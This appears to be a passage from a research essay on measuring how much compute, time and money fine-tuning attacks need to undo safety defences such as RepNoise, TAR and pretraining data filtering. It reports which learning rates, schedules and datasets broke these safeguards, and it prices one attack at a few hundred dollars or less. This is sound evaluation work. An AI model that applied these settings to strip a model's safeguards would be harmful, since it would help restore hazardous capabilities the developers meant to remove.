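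The same caution applies to the learning rate. Two common rules adjust it when the batch size is multiplied by *k*. The linear rule, intended for plain gradient descent, multiplies the learning rate by *k*. It assumes that *k* small steps in roughly the same direction are equivalent to one step *k* times as long. For a fixed amount of data, this keeps the sum of the learning rates over all steps constant.

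The square-root rule, intended for Adam, multiplies the learning rate by √*k* when the batch size grows by a factor of *k*. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which at small batch sizes is mostly noise, and this noise shrinks by √*k* with the larger batch. The useful part of each step therefore grows by √*k* even at a fixed learning rate, and raising the learning rate by √*k* brings the total growth to *k*. Under this rule, the summed learning rate for a fixed amount of data falls as the batch grows, while η√*S*, the movement of a weight with a random gradient, stays constant.

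Experiments support neither rule exactly. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for Adam first grew in proportion to the batch size raised to a power between 0.5 and 1, depending on the task, and then levelled off. Marek and colleagues found a much weaker relationship in a language model with 30 million parameters. When the batch size increased from 1 to 1,024, the square-root rule would have raised the learning rate by a factor of 32, but raising it by a factor of about three worked better.

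This result also shows that the summed learning rate can be a very poor way to compare batch sizes. On the same data, the run with a batch size of one takes 1,024 times as many steps at about a third of the learning rate, so its summed learning rate is over 300 times as high. Yet the outcome is roughly the same, presumably because most of the run's movement cancels out.

The choice of rule matters to anyone trying to reproduce an attack. Suppose the original used a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the new hardware can only fit a batch of four. The linear rule gives a learning rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, the square-root rule gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, and extrapolating from Marek and colleagues gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The largest is about ten times the smallest, and there is no good evidence about which is right for fine-tuning against a safeguard. The safest approach is to try several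 learning rates, which uses more of the attacker's budget.

### How sensitive RepNoise is to the settings

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) documents this kind of sensitivity in the RepNoise defence it introduces. The paper defines resistance in training steps, but in its experiments it describes an attack's strength by learning rate and number of examples.

The RepNoise paper reports attacks that fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained chat model, on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs for one epoch. At a batch size of four, that is 250 or 2,500 steps. At learning rates of 3, 6 and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the version protected by RepNoise ended with harmfulness scores between 0.08 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unprotected model reached 0.47 in the mildest attack, with 1,000 pairs at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and 0.72 to 0.74 in all the others.

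In stronger attacks reported in an appendix, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ raised the protected model's score to 0.74 with the same 10,000 examples and 2,500 steps. A second epoch also broke the defence, but only at learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁵ and above. The learning rate summed over all steps is a reasonable guide to whether these attacks succeeded. Assuming the cosine schedule fell to zero, the sum was 0.10 for the strongest attack in the main results (which failed), 0.20 for the weakest successful two-epoch attack, and 0.375 for the successful one-epoch attack. The failed attack and the successful one-epoch attack both took 2,500 steps, so the step count cannot distinguish them.

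In a separate comparison of learning rates, the unprotected model's harmfulness score was 0.03 after an attack at 10⁻⁵, 0.14 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.72 at 4 × 10⁻⁵. A low enough learning rate can therefore make a model with no added defence look resistant to an entire attack. A high learning rate can also produce a low score. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, the unprotected model scored 0.00 because it could no longer write fluent text. The protected model scored 0.00 for the same reason at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, but stayed fluent at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵, so there was no clean cutoff.

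The settings used to build the defence also matter. Against the attack with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, the standard version of RepNoise held the score to about 0.12. When Rosati and colleagues doubled the learning rate of the defence training, the same attack scored 0.74, and when they trained the defence for two epochs instead of one, it scored 0.78. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, gave scores of 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 for three seeds. The appendix is inconsistent about the third seed, with the defence holding out for three epochs in the text but failing in one in the table. Either way, a step count for RepNoise is a much better description of one particular set of released weights than of the method.

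### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi and colleagues tested whether the published results for RepNoise and TAR would hold under small changes to the attacks. They used the developers' released weights, kept mostly to attacks that the developers claimed each defence could resist, and changed the random seed, training software, schedule or data.

To test RepNoise, Qi and colleagues started with the original code and the same three learning rates. That code always presented the examples in the same order, so repeated runs gave identical results. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times, keeping the number of steps the same. The published scores fell within the range they observed, but at learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

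The standard trainer, which broke RepNoise more consistently, computed the loss only on the response. The original software also included prompt and padding tokens in the loss, so part of each step trained the model to predict those tokens.

The choice of text had a larger effect than learning rate, batch size, schedule or seed. Qi and colleagues trained the protected model on 100 harmless examples for 25 epochs at a batch size of 64, which takes about 50 steps, and largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had found a similar effect with 100 harmful examples from a dataset that was not used to train the defence. About 50 steps at a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ raised harmfulness to 0.74, while the same attack with examples from the defence's training dataset reached only 0.06. The successful attack had a summed learning rate of about 0.0005, roughly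 1/200 of what RepNoise had withstood on text from its training dataset, so correcting for step size would not have predicted the result.

Qi and colleagues compared four of the original attacks on TAR with two new ones. All six ran for 1,000 steps with AdamW and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The summed learning rates below are calculated from the schedules, and the percentages are accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Random guessing scores 25%, and the model scored about 71% before TAR.

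| Attack | Batch size | Schedule | Summed learning rate | Originally reported | Result in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 32 | Constant | 0.020 | About 25% | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Original 2 | 64 | Constant | 0.020 | About 45% | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Original 3 | 64 | 30 warmup steps, then constant | 0.020 | About 25% | Best of five runs above 60% |
| Original 4, with LoRA | 64 | Constant | 0.020 | Safeguard largely broken | Safeguard largely broken |
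| New 1 | 64 | 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 0.010 | Not tested | Consistent success |
| New 2, on text TAR was meant to retain | 64 | 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 0.010 | Not tested | Accuracy largely restored |

In the first and third attacks, the model could stay near random guessing or recover most of its original accuracy depending only on the seed, so a single run at 1,000 steps is weak evidence about TAR.

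The comparison between Original 3 and New 1, which differ only in their schedules, is the clearest case against using the summed learning rate as a budget. New 1 had about half the summed learning rate but succeeded more reliably. The difference seems to come from the first few steps, when Qi and colleagues saw extremely large gradients and a sharp jump in the loss in the original attacks. They suspect that these steps damaged the model, in which case the rest of the attack was partly repairing that damage.

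Longer warmup makes those first steps much smaller. Over the first ten steps, the learning rates sum to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ with a constant schedule, 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 30 warmup steps and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with 100. Since Adam divides by the size of the gradient, a huge gradient doesn't necessarily cause a huge step. But where the loss is that steep, even a normal-sized step may overshoot. With the new schedule, the jump in the loss mostly disappeared. The experiment changed warmup and decay together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps depended heavily on the first few, and that an attacker could avoid the problem by starting with smaller steps.

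### When a step count is good enough

Steps are still a convenient unit because they are easy to count, every training program reports them, and the number doesn't depend on the attacker's chip or its rental price. They also reflect a limit on speed that extra hardware can't remove. An attacker with more chips can process larger batches, but each step has to wait for the one before it, so *S*_min sets a lower limit on how long the attack takes. A defence that raised *S*_min enough would slow down even an attacker with unlimited chips, though the delay is small at the few hundred or few thousand steps used in current tests.

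The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* uses a simple model in which the cost of tampering depends mainly on the cost per step and the number of steps needed. These two factors aren't independent, because a larger batch raises the cost per step and usually reduces the number of steps needed. That number also depends on more than the safeguard, as the experiments on RepNoise and TAR show.

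Steps are most useful as a unit within one fixed recipe. If the model, data, batch size, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and software all stay the same, doubling the steps doubles the number of example passes and roughly doubles the computation. A researcher testing whether a new version of a defence lasts longer than the old one can reasonably count steps, provided the test covers several seeds. Steps are also suitable for [tracking a single attack as it proceeds], where they mark how far the run has got.

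Comparing different defences is harder, even with a fixed recipe, because a test at one learning rate can miss a difference that appears at another. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise alongside Security Vectors, which requires the defender to control the fine-tuning and so would not protect open weights. After 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the two looked about equally good, with harmfulness scores of 0.12 for RepNoise and 0.08 for Security Vectors. After 2,500 steps at 8 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise was still at 0.12, but Security Vectors had risen to 0.66.

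TAR shows that a defence can do well against a fixed fine-tuning recipe because it happens to make that recipe unstable. Using identical settings is fair to the defences in one sense, but an attacker would choose new settings for each one. A step count measured with fixed settings can therefore show only that one defence outlasts another against that particular attack. To support a claim about attackers in general, the evaluator has to tune the attack separately for each defence and report the settings that worked best.

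## Counting compute in FLOPs

FLOPs count the arithmetic operations in a run, so they reflect the model's size, unlike steps and tokens. A run's FLOPs equal the number of tokens processed times the operations per token, which depend mainly on the number of parameters. Some papers write "FLOPS" for the same quantity, but that spelling usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

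### Where 6 × parameters × tokens comes from

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. Suppose a layer has a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W* and receives a list of *k* numbers, *x*, for one token. Its output is:

y = *W*x

The chip uses each of the *dk* weights once, for one multiplication and one addition. The forward pass, which turns text into predictions, therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token.

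The backward pass, which calculates the gradient, takes about twice as many. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers. When it reaches this layer, it already has g_y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output y, and has to calculate two more gradients:

g_x = *W*ᵀ g_y

g_W = g_y xᵀ

The preceding layer needs g_x to continue the calculation, and the optimizer needs g_W to update the weights. Each takes about two operations per weight (for g_W, the additions come from summing over the tokens in the batch). That makes four for the backward pass and six in total:

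*F* ≈ 6 × *P* × *T*

*P* is the number of parameters and *T* the number of processed tokens, including prompts and padding. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) made the formula standard. O'Brien and colleagues also use it, but in what looks like a slip, their appendix gives the backward pass as two operations per parameter, which would make the total four.

The formula leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic, perhaps a dozen operations per weight at each step. This is negligible in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, where a full step processes 32,768 tokens and so takes almost 200,000 operations per weight.

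### When six is the wrong number

LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the software can skip g_W for them. It must still compute g_x to reach the added matrices in earlier layers. The forward and backward passes then take two operations per parameter each, plus a small amount for the added matrices, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. LoRA can save more if the attacker adds matrices only to the last layers, because the backward pass can then stop early.

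In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. *P* should then be the number of active parameters, those that one token uses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5.1 billion are active, so using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of about 23.

The formula also omits the part of attention in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. This part has no weights of its own, and the computation it needs per token grows with sequence length. For sequences of *n* tokens, it adds about 6 × layers × width × *n* operations per token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. The models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it adds about 4% at 2,048 tokens and would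 match the rest of the computation at around 50,000 tokens.

Recomputation can matter more. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, which take a lot of memory to store. Many training runs discard most of them and recompute them when needed, which requires up to one extra forward pass and raises the factor from six to about eight. O'Brien and colleagues report 8.32 for their pretraining runs and attribute the excess over six mainly to recomputation. The attention term could account for most of the remaining 0.32.

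Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate text. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the optimizer makes the highly rated ones more likely. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per parameter. If an attacker generates ten responses of similar length for every one used in training, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for each training token, compared with six for the training itself. A budget that counts only the training text would then omit over three quarters of the compute, even without counting the scoring system.

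| Type of run | Approximate FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Full-parameter training | 6*P* |
| Full-parameter training with recomputed activations | 8*P* |
| LoRA | 4*P* |
| LoRA with recomputed activations | 6*P* |
| Mixture-of-experts model | As above, with active parameters as *P* |
| Long sequences of *n* tokens | Add 6 × layers × width × *n* |
| Reinforcement learning | Add 2*P* for every generated token, including discarded ones |

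### The attack on the filtered models

The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues processed 305 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. For a full-parameter run, this gives:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 305 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

Pretraining the same model on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs by the same formula, so the attack used about 0.055% as much compute. Two of the four attack runs used LoRA, which lowers their compute to about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.037% of the pretraining compute.

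O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for pretraining, 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, because they use the factor of 8.32. Dividing the attack's 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs by that figure would lower the share to 0.040%, even though the attack is the same. They don't say whether they also recomputed activations in the attack runs, so the safest comparison uses a factor of six for both.

A share of 0.055% means the test used far less compute than training a replacement model would take. For a full-parameter attack, though, the share adds no information beyond the token counts, because the parameter count and the factor of six appear in both totals and cancel, leaving 305 million tokens divided by 550 billion.

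The share also depends heavily on how long the developer trained the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example of a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. An attack with 305 million tokens would use 0.00085% as much compute as that model's pretraining, about 1/65 of the share for the filtered models. If a developer reports durability as a share of pretraining compute, a model with short pretraining will look more durable against the same attack.

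Most pretraining text is also unrelated to the knowledge the attacker wants to restore. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. If those were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and the attack's token count is 0.7% of that. A much more selective version removed only 0.94% of documents, or about 4.7 billion tokens on the same assumption, and the attack's token count is about 6.5% of that. These percentages are probably more relevant to relearning than 0.055%, though they depend on how strict the filter is.

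### Comparing models and attacks

FLOPs are most useful for comparing attacks on models of different sizes. An attack on a 69-billion-parameter model would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to process 305 million tokens, while the original 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs would be enough for only about 30 million. A larger model may need fewer tokens to learn the same material, so it's unclear which attack would be the fairer test. A paper that compares defences on models of different sizes therefore has to state whether it kept tokens or FLOPs constant.

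Converting to FLOPs makes little difference when models are similar in size. Tamirisa and colleagues' largest attacks on restricted knowledge processed about 16 million tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues was therefore about 16 times as large in FLOPs and about 19 times as large in tokens.

FLOPs also put tampering that involves no training, and so has no step count, on the same scale as fine-tuning. Such tampering takes less compute than fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remain brittle against it.

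However, an attack that takes fewer FLOPs isn't always easier. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab et al., 2021) argues that common measures of a model's efficiency, such as parameters, FLOPs and speed, can rank the same models in different orders. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, have many parameters for the amount of computation they do. Full-parameter training of gpt-oss-120b on 305 million tokens would take about 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a quarter less than the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models. But the attacker would need enough memory for 17 times as many parameters, which could easily be the harder requirement.

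FLOPs also don't measure how well the attacker uses the compute. The count is the same for the attacks on TAR that differed only in learning-rate schedule, and it is the same whether a model is trained on biology papers or on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. It also doesn't reflect the attacker's skill, because someone who finds good settings in fewer attempts uses just as many FLOPs in the final run.

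### Papers that measure resistance in compute

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) come closest to stating durability in compute. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained some models without any document that a classifier had labelled medical. For others, they filtered individual tokens, either by leaving medical tokens out of the loss ("loss masking") or by also hiding them from the model ("removal").

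The paper's most prominent result is that token removal caused a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model. This is easy to mistake for the cost of an attack, but no attack is involved. Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical text, then estimated how much compute an *unfiltered* model would need in pretraining to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used compute *C*_f and the unfiltered one would need *C*_b, then:

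slowdown = *C*_f / *C*_b

A 7,000-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which trains models to keep unwanted knowledge in a separate set of weights, is cited as a precedent for this kind of comparison.

It measures how limited the model's knowledge is at release. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would train a model with only about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than the smallest model in the range described, so the figure of 7,000 seems to involve some extrapolation.

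Their actual attack gave much smaller differences. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its medical loss matched that of the unfiltered model, choosing the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps. They then expressed the fine-tuning needed as a share of pretraining compute. For comparison, they attacked models protected with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, the other defences withstood the following amounts of fine-tuning relative to RMU:

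| Defence | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 |

Since the models are the same size, the ratios in FLOPs should be about the same. Relearning therefore took about 13 times as much compute after the most effective filter as after unlearning. The figure of 7,000 measures something else and shouldn't appear in a durability claim.

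The result for document filtering looks weak compared with the more than tenfold improvement over circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two papers used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, and the definition of success may also matter. Rathi and Radford found that loss fell steeply in RMU models almost as soon as fine-tuning began, but more gradually in filtered models. An attacker satisfied with partial recovery might therefore find a much larger gap between the two defences than one who needs to match the unfiltered model completely.

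Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to relearn medicine, and the share fell fastest for RMU. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models relearn from fewer tokens, because pretraining text grew in proportion to model size and the share would fall even if the number of fine-tuning tokens stayed constant. Comparing defences at any one model size avoids this problem.

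Other work on relearning still counts iterations. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) defines resistance as an integral over an infinitely long relearning run and approximates it with *K* iterations. The paper describes the upper bound of this measure as the cost of a successful relearning attack, but the number of FLOPs per iteration depends on the model size, batch size and sequence length.

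FLOPs can also measure how much compute the defender uses. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) presents a method that suppresses a model's unwanted abilities, perturbs its weights, and then trains the perturbed model to imitate the unperturbed one. A larger perturbation makes the unwanted abilities harder to relearn but takes more training to repair. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly linearly with compute. The paper reports the amount of repair training in steps, but converting it into FLOPs would allow a direct comparison with the compute used in an attack.

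Building and running O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of their figure for pretraining. That is about 20 times the compute of one full-parameter attack, although the developer uses it only once and every attacker has to supply their own compute.

### How the EU counts a modification

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models contain the most detailed official rules for counting the compute used to modify a model. Under these rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Providers have duties under the EU's AI Act, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding, and can impose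 fines from 2 August 2026.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models. For these other models, the modifier counts only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. For models with systemic risk, the total is cumulative and also includes most other compute that improves the model's abilities.

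| Activity | Counts towards the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Updating the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
| Evaluating the model | No |
| Failed experiments in generating data, if the results are discarded | No |

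Counting discarded samples makes a large difference for reinforcement learning. If someone generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the cumulative total includes all 100. In the earlier example, which has the same ratio, this raises the count from 6*P* to 26*P* per training token. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the compute used to generate samples would probably not count at all.

The Commission accepts the formula 6*PT* for large models that aren't mixtures of experts, and any other method accurate to within 30%. An estimate that used a factor of six for a LoRA run, where four is right, would fall just outside that margin. The rules also exclude recomputation, so the pretraining compute of O'Brien and colleagues' models would be about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, rather than the reported 3.14 × 10²².

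A footnote on attention appears to contain an error. It states that the attention term is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, but the derivation gives this condition for the model's width. Taken literally, the footnote would mean that attention is negligible in a billion-parameter model even with a context of many millions of tokens, when it would in fact dominate the computation.

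The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models equally. A fixed number of FLOPs would affect larger models more, because training them on the same amount of text takes more compute. But the parameter count cancels out of the ratio, so the relative threshold for full-parameter training is a third of the original number of training tokens. That is 12 trillion tokens for the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion, and 1 trillion for a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion.

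Successful attacks on safeguards can use far less compute than this. Even the attack by O'Brien and colleagues used only about 1/600 of a third of the pretraining compute. The attack that largely undid RepNoise with 100 harmless examples was smaller still. If those examples averaged 200 tokens, it processed about 500,000 tokens on a model that Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion, which is one four-millionth of the pretraining compute. Both models fall short of the 10²³ FLOPs that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, but an attack on a larger model would also be well below the one-third threshold if the proportions were the same. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the threshold is meant to exclude most fine-tuning, so staying below it is not evidence that a modification has left a model's safeguards intact.

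## From FLOPs to GPU-hours, wall-clock time and dollars

Attackers rent or own chips, so the arithmetic in an attack has to become chip time before it has a price. A GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) occupied for one hour, whether it spends that hour calculating or waiting. The conversion is:

GPU-hours = FLOPs / (3,600 × peak rate × utilization)

The peak rate is the number of operations per second that the chip could perform if it never had to wait, and utilization is the share of that rate the run achieves.

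### How busy the chips are

O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks on Nvidia H200 chips. For 16-bit numbers, the H200 has the same peak rate as the older H100, 989 × 10¹² operations per second, but it has more memory. At that rate, one chip would finish their longest attack in about three and a half hours. The attack actually took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 GPU-hours, so its utilization was about 10%:

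1.26 × 10¹⁹ / (34 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.10

This is for a full-parameter run. A LoRA run needs about a third less arithmetic, so if it took just as long, its utilization was about 7%. Nvidia also advertises a peak rate twice as high, which applies only to matrices with a particular pattern of zeros. Using that rate would halve the calculated utilization.

In pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues achieved 558 × 10¹² operations per second on each H100, which they report as 56% utilization. That figure includes the operations spent recomputing activations to save memory. Counting only six operations per parameter per token, as in the calculation above, gives about 41%. They also compare their speed with an estimated practical maximum for an H100 of 794.5 × 10¹², which gives 70%. All three percentages describe the same runs, so converting FLOPs into hours requires a utilization figure that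 counts operations in the same way as the FLOP total. Combining the 56% with a count that leaves out recomputation would make the pretraining look 28% shorter than it was.

On the same basis, the chips were about four times as busy in pretraining as in the attack. O'Brien and colleagues don't discuss the difference. The 17 hours may include pauses to test the model, or the fine-tuning software may have been less efficient than the pretraining software. Small batches could also be responsible, since 16 sequences split between two chips give each chip little to do between updates. Or the 17 hours might cover all four attack runs on a model, since the paper says only that "these attacks" took that long. Utilization would then be about 35%, and an average run would take 8.5 GPU-hours. Seventeen hours per run seems the more natural reading, and the calculations below use it, but the other reading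 would cut every cost by three quarters.

Low utilization also makes the attack larger relative to pretraining when both are measured in chip time instead of FLOPs. Pretraining one model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, so the attack used 0.22% as much chip time but 0.055% as many FLOPs. The share of chip time is closer to what an attacker would pay, but better software could lower it without weakening the safeguard.

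### What the attack costs to rent

The rental bill is only one part of the cost:

dollars = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + storage + setup + data

In late November 2026, the cloud company Nebius charged $5.40 per hour for an on-demand H200 (*AI Cloud pricing*). At that rate, the 34 GPU-hours would cost about $184 before tax. Nebius also rented out preemptible H200s, which it can take back while the customer is using them, from $0.79 per hour. At that price, the attack would cost about $27. Preemptible prices can change every 15 minutes, and an attacker whose run is interrupted has to restart from the last saved copy.

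Storage adds little to the bill if the attacker deletes the data afterwards. On Nebius' shared file system, 1,000 GiB costs $80 for a month but about $2 for 17 hours. Setup can cost more, because the attacker also pays for the GPUs while installing software and fixing errors. Five hours of setup on two H200s would add $54, not counting the attacker's time.

Data costs are much harder to estimate. The WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000. If an attacker had to commission something similar, renting chips for this run would make up less than 0.1% of their total spending.

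### Why a dollar figure needs a date, a region and a purchase mode

The price of the same run rose during 2026. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters story from September, reported that on-demand rates for selected chips would rise by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Zhao Ying's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, put the H200's increase at 20%, from $4.50 to $5.40. An earlier round of increases, announced in May, had raised Nebius' on-demand prices by 29% on average. If the H200 rose by that average, the attack would have cost about $119 before May, $153 in the summer and $184 from October. A durability claim stated in dollars would have grown by more than half with no change to the safeguard or the attack.

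Prices also differ at any one time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 per hour across 36 listings, while an index of actual transactions at specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74. Long contracts are cheaper per hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* priced a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. The table applies these prices to the 34 GPU-hours, assuming an H100 would take as long as an H200.

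| Price | Chip | Date | Per GPU-hour | 34 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, preemptible (lowest) | H200 | November 2026 | $0.79 | $27 |
| One-year contract | H100 | October 2025 | $1.70 | $58 |
| One-year contract | H100 | March 2026 | $2.35 | $80 |
| Transaction index | H100 | October 2026 | $2.74 | $93 |
| Median advertised price | H100 | October 2026 | $3.53 | $120 |
| Nebius, on demand | H100 | November 2026 | $4.50 | $153 |
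| Nebius, on demand | H200 | November 2026 | $5.40 | $184 |

The highest cost is almost seven times the lowest, but not every attacker can get every price. A one-year contract at $2.35 per hour commits the customer to over $20,000 per chip, so the $80 cost applies only to an attacker who already has such a contract for other reasons.

Rental prices also depend on location. In September 2026, the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market began publishing rental prices for Southeast Asia, labelling each with the chip, its memory, the server type, the region and the commitment (on demand, preemptible, one year or three years). Its *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026) lists Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia as separate regions. Prices are harder to compare in China. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* cites the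 company's chief analyst for computing power, who described a market with inconsistent hardware specifications, opaque transaction prices and several ways of quoting a price.

A durability claim can use much the same labels. "About $184" becomes "34 H200-hours, or about $184 at Nebius' on-demand list price in November 2026, before tax". The claim should also state the region if it affects the price. Readers can then recalculate the cost with their own prices.

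### GPU-hours on different chips

GPU-hours aren't interchangeable either, because a faster chip does more in an hour. The next table shows how long the same attack would take on four chips that Nebius rents, if each ran at 10% utilization. The peak rates are Nvidia's figures for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Peak rate (10¹² operations per second) | GPU-hours | On-demand price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
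| L40S | 362 | 93 | $1.55 | $144 |
| H100 | 989 | 34 | $4.50 | $153 |
| H200 | 989 | 34 | $5.40 | $184 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 15 | $8.50 | $127 |

The GPU-hours differ by a factor of six, but the cost differs by less than 50%, because faster chips cost more to rent. Dollars may therefore be a better unit than GPU-hours for comparing attacks on different hardware in the same month, despite the problems with dated prices. However, the assumption of equal utilization is doubtful, because a small job that leaves an H200 mostly idle could easily leave a B200 even more idle.

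### Wall-clock time

Wall-clock time is how long the attacker waits from start to finish. If the work divides perfectly:

wall-clock time = GPU-hours / number of GPUs

By this formula, the 34 GPU-hours would take 34 hours on one H200, 17 on two and just over four on eight. But the steps run one after another, so extra chips can help only by splitting each batch between them or by allowing a larger batch, which reduces the number of steps needed.

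O'Brien and colleagues used 16 sequences per step, which an attacker could spread over 16 chips. The run would then take about two hours at best, and probably longer, because the chips have to combine their gradients before each update. For a full-parameter run on this model, each chip's gradient fills about 14 GB at two bytes per weight, no matter how few sequences it processes. As each chip's share of the batch shrinks, it therefore spends a larger fraction of its time communicating. If utilization fell by half, the run would take about four hours and the rental bill would double. Using more than 16 chips would require splitting individual sequences or the model itself, which involves even more communication.

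With a batch of 128 sequences and an eighth as many steps, the attacker could use 128 chips and finish in about 16 minutes at best. But extra chips save little time once the batch exceeds the critical batch size. In the earlier example of a safeguard with a critical batch size of 16, an attacker who went from 16 chips to 128, with one sequence on each, would finish in a little over half the time and pay 4.5 times as much.

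Memory sets a lower limit on the number of chips. Full-parameter training with Adam usually needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, gradients and optimizer's running averages. A 6.9-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 110 GB, plus memory for activations, which fits on one H200 (141 GB) but not on one H100 (80 GB). For the same model, LoRA needs only about 14 GB for the original weights, plus a small amount for the added matrices. Full-parameter training of gpt-oss-120b would need nearly 1.9 TB, or at least 14 H200s. An attacker with fewer chips could move some of the data to slower memory, but the run would take longer.

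Wall-clock time is therefore the hardest unit to carry over from one attacker to another. A claim that a safeguard withstood "17 hours of fine-tuning" could mean 17 GPU-hours or 17,000. Even if the number and type of chips are stated, the time depends on how fast the chips can communicate and how well the software uses them.

Wall-clock time still matters to an attacker with a deadline, such as someone who needs the model before a particular event or has access to a borrowed cluster for one night. If each step takes at least half a second, 10,000 steps take at least 83 minutes on any number of chips. A deadline also makes preemptible chips less attractive, because an interruption could make the attacker miss it. The attacks in the current literature take hours at most on suitable hardware, so few deadlines would be short enough to matter.

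### Owned hardware and hosted fine-tuning

Someone who already owns suitable chips pays very little for one more run. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 34 GPU-hours use about 24 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, that costs less than $4, not counting power for cooling and the rest of the server. A researcher or employee using an institution's cluster may pay nothing.

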